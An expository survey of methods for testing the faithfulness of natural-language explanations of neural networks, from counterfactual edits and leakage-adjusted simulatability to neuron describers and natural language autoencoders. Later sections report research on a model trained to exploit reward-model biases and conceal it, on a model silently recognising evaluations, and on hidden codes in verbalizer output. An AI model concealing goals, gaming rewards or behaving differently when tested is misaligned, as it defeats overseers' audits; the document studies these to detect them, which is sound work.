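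In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second reads "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer switched to "contradiction". The new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

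Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the edited one, $f$ the model's answer, $W$ the inserted words and $e'$ the explanation of the new answer. The test counts the explanation as unfaithful if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad W \cap e' = \varnothing$$

that is, if the answer changed and the explanation contains none of the inserted words. A trained language model suggests four insertions at each of four random places, and the team also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Across four kinds of model, they found an insertion that changed the answer and went unmentioned for 31% to 37% of the inference examples. For commonsense questions the range was 49% to 59%, and for a task called ComVE, which is to pick the sentence that violates common sense, it was 43% to 52%. They read 800 of the explanations and found none that mentioned the insertion in other words.

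These percentages don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful. The program tries many insertions and needs only one to succeed, so a longer search would probably raise the percentages. A model whose answers rarely change would get a low percentage however bad its explanations were. An insertion may also change the model's answer indirectly, by making it rely more on other words. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is rare but didn't investigate it. An explanation can also pass the test by repeating the whole input, because it then contains every inserted word.

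A 2024 refinement by Siegel and colleagues deals with that last problem. According to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), it checks whether explanations mention edits more often when the edits have larger effects on the model's probabilities. Suppose four edits shift the probabilities by 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The correlation between mention and effect is 0.97 if the explanations mention only the two edits with large effects, but there is no correlation if they mention all four, so the test does not reward mentioning everything.

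Atanasova and colleagues also built a new input from a model's explanation. The model had labeled a pair of sentences "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it labeled one as implying the other. If the stated reason had been enough to produce the original label, the model should have labeled the new pair "neutral" too.

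They could do this for only 39% to 45% of the inference examples, because the test depends on explanations that follow familiar templates. The answer changed for 8% to 10% of all inference examples, or about a fifth of those they could test. For ComVE, where they could test every example, it changed for 23% to 40%.

The weakness of this test is that it assumes a faithful explanation contains everything needed to reach the answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. One person's explanation, that this usually indicates a good time, makes sense only alongside the question. On one set of commonsense questions, a model chose the correct answer 85% of the time from human explanations alone and 90% of the time when it also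 had the questions.

### Editing photographs

Photographs are harder to edit than sentences. Painting over the water behind a grebe may leave a patch unlike anything in the training pictures, and the patch itself could change the label. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* extends both the insertion test and Siegel's version to pictures, and stresses that edits should change whole objects while keeping the picture natural.

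*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) starts from the explanation instead:

1. A vision–language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visible things that the explanation mentions.
3. An image-editing model changes those things in the picture.
4. The vision–language model answers the question again and gives a new explanation.
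5. A language model compares the two responses and scores their consistency.

On 120 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than four models with public weights. Using a different image editor made little difference.

Removing a feature that an explanation cites tests whether that feature affected the network's answer, while the insertion test checks whether an explanation mentions something that did. For example, suppose a network reports drapes whenever it detects a bed, but its explanation cites fabric beside the window. When the editor removes the fabric, the network still detects the bed and answers "yes", so the explanation correctly fails the test.

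The scoring in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) is less convincing because it partly measures whether the model being tested is right about the picture. Under the paper's instructions, the language model that acts as judge gives 5 out of 5 when the new answer and explanation both correctly reflect the edited picture, and 3 when the answer does but the explanation is weak.

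Suppose the network answers "yes" and faithfully explains that it did so because there is a bed. The editor removes the bed but leaves the drapes, and the network now answers "no". This confirms that the bed mattered, but "no" is wrong for the edited picture, so the judge would presumably give a low score. Another model might also cite the bed, then keep answering "yes" after the bed is gone and cite the drapes instead. It could score 5, although its answer evidently hadn't depended on the bed. A better rule would check whether the answer changed as the original explanation implied, whether or not the new answer is correct.

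### Searching for contradictions

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for pairs of explanations that contradict each other. They took a model for the inference task and wrote rules that turn one of its explanations into an opposing statement, for example by deleting "not". They trained a second model to work backwards from an explanation to an input that might produce it, and applied it to the opposing statement. Finally, they gave the resulting input to the original model and checked whether that model produced the opposing statement word for word.

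In one pair, the first sentence of the input is about a man snowboarding. When the second sentence placed him outside in the snow, the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside. When the second sentence placed him outside without mentioning snow, the model's explanation was that snowboarding is *not* done outside, and its answer was "contradiction".

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. In a sample of 100, people judged 82 of the new inputs realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the test examples. The team found no contradictions by hand, so the automatic search was useful, but a model can be inconsistent in ways the search would miss.

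A contradiction between two explanations is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the fault. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same picture, and says in one explanation that there is a dog and in the other that there isn't. The model may have recognised the dog only when processing one of the questions. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the model's recognition of dogs.

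The snowboarding model may be a similar case. It computes its answer from its explanation alone, so the false statement about snowboarding probably caused the wrong answer. Consistency is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A narrator that cites red eyes for every grebe is consistent even if the classifier relies on the water in the image.

### Comparing what affects the answer and the explanation

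If a model's explanation is based on the process that produced its answer, the same disturbances should affect both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on models that write the two together. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. At each noise level, they recorded how many answers changed and how much the explanations improved another model's accuracy at finding the correct answer.

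On one set of commonsense questions, the model's answers and explanations both stayed sound until the noise variance reached about 15, and failed at about 20. With little noise, the model answered a question about a hamburger with "have fun" and gave sensible explanations. At a variance of 20, it stopped giving a proper answer and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger".

Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that answers and explanations were strongly associated in these models. But noise that makes the input unreadable would ruin both outputs even if two unrelated networks produced them. Failure at similar noise levels is therefore only weak evidence that the outputs are connected, though failure at different levels would be evidence against a connection.

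Their other, more specific test ranked words by importance, using the size of the gradient of an answer's score, which measures how much the score would change if the numbers for a word changed slightly. The team hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of words, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. Hiding the words that mattered most for the answer damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also damaged the answers. This held for all three datasets.

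That is encouraging, but we would expect roughly the same result from separate models that both need the main words of the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Planting a shortcut

When researchers don't know why a model made a decision, they can test its explanations by supplying a reason themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this with language models in 2023 by adding a suggestion such as "the answer is A" to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Later researchers did the same with marks and hints in pictures.

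For an image classifier and a separate narrator, a stricter version could go like this:

1. Put a small tag on every grebe photograph in the training set and train a classifier on the result.
2. Remove the tag from new grebe photographs and add it to photographs of other birds. If the label follows the tag, the classifier relies on it.
3. Run the narrator on tagged grebes and record whether it gives the tag as the reason.
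4. Repeat with a classifier that learned from untagged photographs, using the same tagged grebes.

A faithful narrator would give the tag as the reason only for the classifier that relies on it. Without a comparison between the two classifiers, a narrator could pass by mentioning every tag it detects. The comparison turns the two-classifier argument into an experiment, since both classifiers give the same photographs the same labels and differ only in their reasons.

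The 2016 bird narrator would almost certainly fail, because the workers' sentences it learned from don't mention tags. To find out whether vocabulary is the only problem, the experimenter could first teach the narrator to describe tags in other photographs.

A narrator that reports tags may still miss subtler shortcuts, because a tag that settles the label by itself is a much simpler reason than the mixture of features behind most decisions. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that one shouldn't expect a model to mention a cue it doesn't recognise. That may explain why a narrator leaves the tag out, but if the tag changed the label, the explanation still omits the main cause.

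### Can an observer predict the decision?

Another approach is to measure how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulatability. But an explanation can help simply by giving away the answer, as in Park and colleagues' test with human guessers.

Hase and colleagues introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to deal with this. Their observer is itself a language model, trained to predict another model's answers. It makes three predictions for each example: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example counts as leaking. The score is the average improvement among leaking examples and the average improvement among the others, with equal weight for each group:

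$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in G_k}\left(c_i^{\,x,e} - c_i^{\,x}\right), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

Here $G_1$ is the group of leaking examples, $G_0$ is the group of non-leaking ones, and $n_k$ is the number of examples in group $k$. The value $c_i^{\,x,e}$ is 1 if the observer is right about example $i$ when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The value $c_i^{\,x}$ is defined the same way, but the observer has only the input.

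In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, the explanation gives the label away in 80, and the observer's accuracy on those rises from 0.85 to 0.95. In the other 20, the explanation doesn't give the label away and misleads the observer, whose accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Overall accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.88, so the explanations appear to help by 0.06. But the adjusted score is 0, because it is the average of the changes in the two groups, 0.10 and −0.10.

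The team compared human explanations with those from four kinds of model. Scores are in percentage points. The middle rows differ in whether one model both answers and explains, and in whether the model writes its explanation for a particular answer.

| Source of the explanations | Inference task | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Separate explaining and answering models, one explanation per possible answer | 6.7 | 10.3 |
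| One model, explanation written for its answer | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Separate models, explanation written without an answer | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| One model, explanation written without an answer | −15.8 | −7.1 |

Models did better when they wrote an explanation for a particular answer. The best models may not beat people on the inference task, because the margins of error are large, about 4.5 points either way for the score of 6.7. Giving equal weight to explanations that leak the answer and those that don't adds to the uncertainty. The team estimates that about 97% of human explanations for the inference task leak the answer, so the remaining 3% determine half the score.

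Hase and colleagues checked the automatic observer by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their scores for individual examples correlated only moderately with the observer's (0.29). They also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5, and the ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. On the inference task, explanations that did so averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. This is another reason not to treat human ratings as a test of faithfulness.

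But a high LAS doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. LAS depends only on inputs, answers and explanations, so the two-classifier argument applies to it. To tell the two classifiers apart, the observer would have to predict their answers for edited pictures.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the usual tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, meaning they check whether a model's outputs fit together when its input changes. A model might use some of its weights to produce answers and others to produce explanations, and still give outputs that agree. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and conclude that nobody can yet claim to have measured faithfulness.

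Eight of the tests disagreed widely when run on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For the inference task, 65% of explanations from the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 passed the insertion test, but only 1% passed the test with a suggested answer. The tests' changes hardly affected the answers of GPT-2, an older and weaker model, so it got 100% on tests that required the answer to stay the same and 0% on tests that required it to change.

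Some disagreement between tests is unsurprising, since an explanation can mention an inserted word and still leave out a suggestion from the user. But because of this disagreement, a percentage from one test can't be treated as a measure of a model's overall faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which doesn't edit the input to change the answer. It hides many different combinations of input words and calculates how much each word contributes to the answer, on average. It then does the same for every word of the explanation and averages the results. If the contributions to the answer form a list $p$ and those to the explanation a list $q$, the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

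$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. For a picture of a bird, suppose the water, the eye and the beak contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the label, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation. The score is then 0.17 / 0.66, or about 0.26. It is low because the explanation depends mainly on the eye, while the label depends mainly on the water.

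Most measured scores were close to zero. On the inference task, the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 scored −0.11 and its chat version scored 0.13. Parcalabescu and Frank think the measure gets closer to a model's workings, but they say it too measures self-consistency. A model can rely on the same words for two outputs but use them differently in each.

Parcalabescu and Frank extended their earlier work to pictures in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024). Most of the vision–language models they tested were less self-consistent than language models. Text mattered more than the picture for both answers and explanations, but the picture contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers. Someone reading the explanation might therefore overestimate how much the answer depended on the picture.

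One reply to the objection is that changing the input does reveal causes. A tester can check the explanation "the classifier relied on the water" by replacing the water, without examining the weights, because the explanation isn't about particular weights. The objection is stronger against an explanation that lists the steps of a computation, because different computations can respond to edits in the same way.

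Another reply is to test measures of faithfulness on models where the correct result is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by knowledge editing, which changes particular facts that a language model has learned. Suppose an edit makes a model treat a certain animal as a bird, and the model then says that the animal lays eggs. A good measure should score an explanation that calls the animal a bird higher than one that calls it a fish. The paper found shortcomings in existing measures and recommends choosing measures by how well they make such distinctions. Its results depend on whether the edits worked as intended, which is hard to confirm.

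### Which tests suit a separate narrator

Most of these tests were designed for a single model that writes both the answer and the explanation. When the classifier and narrator are separate networks, the tester has to run both on each edited picture, and several tests become less useful.

| Test | Access the tester needs | Use with a separate narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the picture and check whether the explanation mentions the edit | Outputs of both networks | Good, if the narrator has words for the edit |
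| Edit what the explanation mentions | Outputs of both networks | Good, if scored by whether the label changes as the explanation implies |
| Search for contradictions | Outputs only | Limited, because a classifier takes no question that the tester could vary |
| Add noise to the input's internal representation | Internals of both networks | Weak, because noise can break unrelated networks together |
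| Compare importance by gradients | Internals of both networks | Possible, but similar importance doesn't prove a connection |
| CC-SHAP | Output probabilities for many partly hidden inputs | Possible with an adaptation to image regions |
| Plant a shortcut | Ability to retrain the classifier, or a cue that sways it | Good, especially with a second classifier for comparison |
| LAS | Outputs for many examples, plus an observer | Limited, because it can't separate classifiers that give the same labels |

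The editing tests require only a model's outputs, so outsiders can run them on a commercial model whose weights are secret. A narrator like the one for birds takes the classifier's activations as input, so whoever operates it already has some access to the classifier's internals. They can also replace the classifier's last layer without changing the narrator, which is impossible with a single model. If the new layer gives the same labels for different reasons, the explanations should change, but the bird narrator's wouldn't, because it doesn't receive that layer's weights.

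## Putting a network's internal activity into words

The bird narrator receives a classifier's activations but describes the bird. Other narrators describe the activations themselves, such as what a single unit responds to or what information a layer contains at a given moment. Researchers can record activations exactly, so they can check these descriptions against the recordings. But a description of the activations is at most part of an explanation, because what the network does with them depends on its later layers.

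### What a single neuron responds to

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduces MILAN, a program that describes each neuron in a vision network with a short phrase. One neuron in the paper is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on other grass. Earlier programs, which chose from a fixed list of labels, could easily have called it a grass neuron.

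MILAN finds the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where it is active. It then needs a phrase for what those regions have in common. To show it how people do this, the team took sets of regions from about 20,000 neurons in seven networks and had three Mechanical Turk workers describe each set. From these descriptions MILAN learns two probabilities. One, $p(d \mid E)$, is the probability that a person would use the description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The other, $p(d)$, is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

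$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Suppose people would call a set of regions "green areas" 2% of the time and "grass near animals" 1% of the time. An ordinary captioning program would choose "green areas". But if people use "green areas" for one neuron in 100 and "grass near animals" for one in 100,000, the scores are −2.99 and −2.30, and MILAN chooses the more specific phrase. (These numbers are invented, but $\lambda = 0.2$ is the team's value. A larger one penalises common words such as "the" and produces broken sentences.)

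On networks that MILAN hadn't trained on, its phrases resembled the workers' phrases somewhat more than ordinary captions did. They scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.27 to 0.34 for the captions. Some of MILAN's phrases were badly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron that a worker had described as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison with the workers' phrases a sanity check, which seems right, since the workers were given only the same 15 pictures as MILAN.

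In a stronger test, the team planted a shortcut by training a classifier on ten kinds of object and writing the correct name in the corner of half the training pictures. The classifier got 58.8% of test pictures right when they had random names in the corner, and 69.9% without the misleading names. MILAN's phrases mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of those units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while deleting units chosen without regard to their phrases raised it by less than one. (The gain was 3.1 points when the team didn't use the misleading pictures to decide how many units to delete.) The team had used the phrases to find units that helped the shortcut work, although deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

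*CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating neuron descriptions, points out that MILAN still depends on its collection of human descriptions, which limits its use on other tasks. *DeViL* (2023), a related system, describes a layer's response to a single picture, and its developers trained one version of it on MILAN's collection.

A description such as "words and letters" also combines two claims about a neuron, which Jing Huang and colleagues separated in 2023. The first is that the neuron is active on all inputs that fit the phrase and no others. The second is that changing the neuron's activation changes the network's behaviour in the way the phrase suggests. They tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named.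 The problem may get worse in larger models. The Bau Lab's notes on this line of work, *Automated Interpretability*, report that explanation scores "plummet" as the explained model grows.

### An agent that runs experiments first

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) cites Huang's result as a reason not to trust descriptions without further experiments. The paper's system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a vision–language model, to write and run small programs that test a neuron before describing it. It usually begins with the 15 pictures that activate the neuron most, as MILAN does. It can then generate new pictures or edit existing ones. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can compare its responses to a bow tie on a pet and one on a child. MAIA can also use a new instance of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe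 what a group of pictures has in common. The team added this tool to make MAIA's hypothesis less likely to bias its interpretation of the results.

The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision networks. For each neuron, GPT-4 used the descriptions to write prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and pictures that shouldn't. For the description "intricate masks", the prompts might be for a Venetian mask and a red bus. The team generated the pictures and measured the neuron's activation on each. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as those of human experts who had the same tools.

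That is evidence about new pictures, which MILAN's comparison with human phrases does not provide. But a mask is easy to tell from a bus, so a description can pass the test even if it is too broad or too narrow. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore also built artificial neurons from object detectors, so that they knew exactly what each one responded to. They report that MAIA's descriptions of these neurons were also comparable to the experts'. They add that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples.

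To find out whether the grebe classifier relied on water, a person could ask MAIA and have it edit the water out of the images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, an agent that investigates this kind of question with a modified version of MAIA's tools. Such agents are slower than the bird narrator, but they get their reasons by testing the network.

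### The problem of training data

A language model that could describe what a network's activations contain, without a new experiment each time, would be useful, but correct descriptions to train it on are hard to find. Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) tried this approach in *Neurons to Words*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They turned the 1,568 activations of its first layer into a string of letters, with "z" for zero and "v" for very high, and trained a language model to read the string and list the shapes in the picture, such as corners and diagonals.

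The correct answers came from the pictures, most of which the team had generated by drawing the shapes. If the language model correctly writes "one corner, one diagonal", the activations must contain enough information to work that out. But the digit network might not use the corner. Much like the bird narrator, the language model learned to use the activations to describe the input.

### Natural language autoencoders

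In May 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way to train such a narrator without correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another network can rebuild the activations from it. The networks they describe are language models, mainly versions of Anthropic's Claude, and not image classifiers. The method works like this:

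1. The target model processes a text. The program records its activations at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. This gives a long list of numbers, $h$.
2. The narrator, which the team calls the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one token, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list. This is the reconstructor, $R$.
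4. The program compares the two lists and adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring them closer. The target model doesn't change.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation from the difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals. Gradients can't pass directly through sampled words, so the verbalizer learns from rewards, as the bird narrator did. A description gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals.

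The team reports the quality of the match as

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss a fair amount.

Training from scratch didn't work because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" where each passage broke off. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. Claude's summaries were guesses, and the verbalizer kept their style of short paragraphs through the end of training. This stage may partly explain why the descriptions read like insight into a mind.

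The descriptions can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the question. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

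The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, of a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and didn't become rarer with training. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the team could establish this only for statements about the text that the target model had read. Statements about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against that text, may be wrong just as often.

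### A hidden motivation

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motivation. They trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, also a language model, had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

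Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other tools for inspecting the network. The agent had no access to the model's training data in either case. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbalizer's descriptions of the response mentioned known biases of reward models.

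The gain is large in relative terms, though more than five attempts in six still failed. It is also harder to interpret because the team changed the grading. They adapted an existing grading program and added a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the original had given reports with such evidence too little credit. The change may well have been fair, but an agent with the autoencoder had more of this evidence to offer. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since autoencoders at a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search the documents that contained the fictional study, it did well without the autoencoder, and adding the autoencoder gave no benefit.

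The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so the fictional study had shaped its weights too. It could have written about reward models partly from knowledge stored in those weights, with the activations serving only as a prompt. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what those particular activations contained, but hardly to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way.

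### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Training rewards only how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a close match shows the text is sufficient to identify an activation, but that the text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

A short argument supports them. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, and let $\pi$ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "water" and "red eye" wherever they occur. Make a new verbalizer that applies the rule to everything it writes, and a new reconstructor that undoes the rule before it reads:

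$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$$

Then

$$R'(V'(h)) = R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

The rebuilt activations are the same, so the reconstruction error is too. If the original descriptions were true, many of the new ones would be false, yet both pairs would get the same score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Chalnev's independent work on a similar method, in which the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes, which detect a property with a weighted sum of the activations, were better at classifying the same activations.

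Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. This counts against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but it wouldn't expose the swap above, because the French translation would still mean "water" and the reconstructor could still treat that as a red eye. A private code is a real risk, since in early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the score went up.

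The words stay close to their usual meanings mostly because both networks begin as language models that already use "water" for water. The summaries reinforce this, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far during the main training. A wholesale swap of meanings is therefore unlikely. Smaller distortions are easier to imagine, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a test for them, which reverses a single claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. The paper warns that the reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. In a similar test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which claims to believe.

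The best reply to the worry about codes comes from edited descriptions. The couplet's first line ends with "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the results. They then added it to the model's activations at that point:

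$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This would be hard to explain if the reconstructor had been using "mouse" as a code for something else.

Inserting the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model received a request for an odd number along with a snippet of code that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, though nobody had inserted the word "odd". However, the rhyme edit worked only about half the time, and the researchers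 couldn't reproduce the number experiment through the public version of the model.

### Reading the activations or guessing from context

A description can be true and still reveal nothing about the target model. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so a narrator could recover the gist and then add a description of processing that would be plausible for any language model.

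In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier methods for putting activations into words convey information that can be learned from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They used questions such as which currency a country uses. One method, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a language model without further training. Another, LIT, trains a language model to answer questions from all of a layer's activations. For comparison, they gave the same language models the original text and no activations.

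| What the narrator received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All activations from a layer (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| The text, without activations | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage. In a follow-up, the team trained a network to rebuild the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method did about as well as LIT on most question types. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a narrator has learned anything about the target model beyond the model's input text.

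They then gave the target model knowledge that the narrator lacked, by training it on biographies of invented people. When a person's traits fitted the stereotypes that go with the name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the traits among the people, LIT's score fell to 3%, and with made-up names and made-up traits it was zero. The team also tried the reverse, in which the narrator had learned the made-up facts and the target model hadn't. A faithful narrator should have scored zero, but LIT gave the narrator's own facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. (There were at most ten possible answers per question, so lucky guesses probably account for some of this.)

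The zeros are limited evidence against the narrators, because the activations may have contained little of this knowledge. In a related experiment, a linear probe could extract the invented traits only 18% to 38% of the time. But the reverse experiment shows how a narrator's own knowledge can be mistaken for the target model's.

The same doubt applies to autoencoders, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their evaluations. Even the rabbit is easy to guess from a line about a carrot that ends with "grab it". The autoencoder's descriptions are too short to copy a long text in full, but they sometimes contain sentences quoted from it.

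The doubt also applies to a finding that attracted attention. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model was treating the task as a test on 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The model itself rarely mentioned this suspicion. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the signs of suspicion decreased or stayed the same. A verbalizer that guessed from context would produce the same result, because the rewritten questions look less like tests. In a better check, the researchers changed the model's activations directly. The signs became more frequent when they added a pattern associated with being tested, and rarer when they subtracted it. This would be expected if the verbalizer reads the activations, although changing them can also change what the model writes.

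Some of the best outside evidence comes from language models altered by further training to conceal a particular word, as in the party game Taboo. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had the autoencoder describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the altered models. Subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, including information about the text, and an autoencoder built for the original model has no other obvious source for the word. The test is still simple, since naming a single hidden word is easier than naming a reason.

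*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rebuilds the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and proposes further tests in which researchers know the answer. One would check whether descriptions of the model's activity while it reads English essays reveal the writers' native language, which the model might detect but not mention.

### Asking the activations a question

An autoencoder describes whatever helps the reconstruction, which may not be what the researcher wants to know. An activation oracle takes a question along with the activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues copied the target model, added a small set of trainable weights, and trained it on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end processor, while the main stage of training an autoencoder for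 the larger Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen.

The question also causes errors by suggesting an answer. If someone asks whether the model believes that a user is Russian, an oracle can say yes because the question makes it plausible. The autoencoder had no such hint when it mentioned Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about ten points. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then asking again with the options reversed in case the oracle favoured the last one mentioned.

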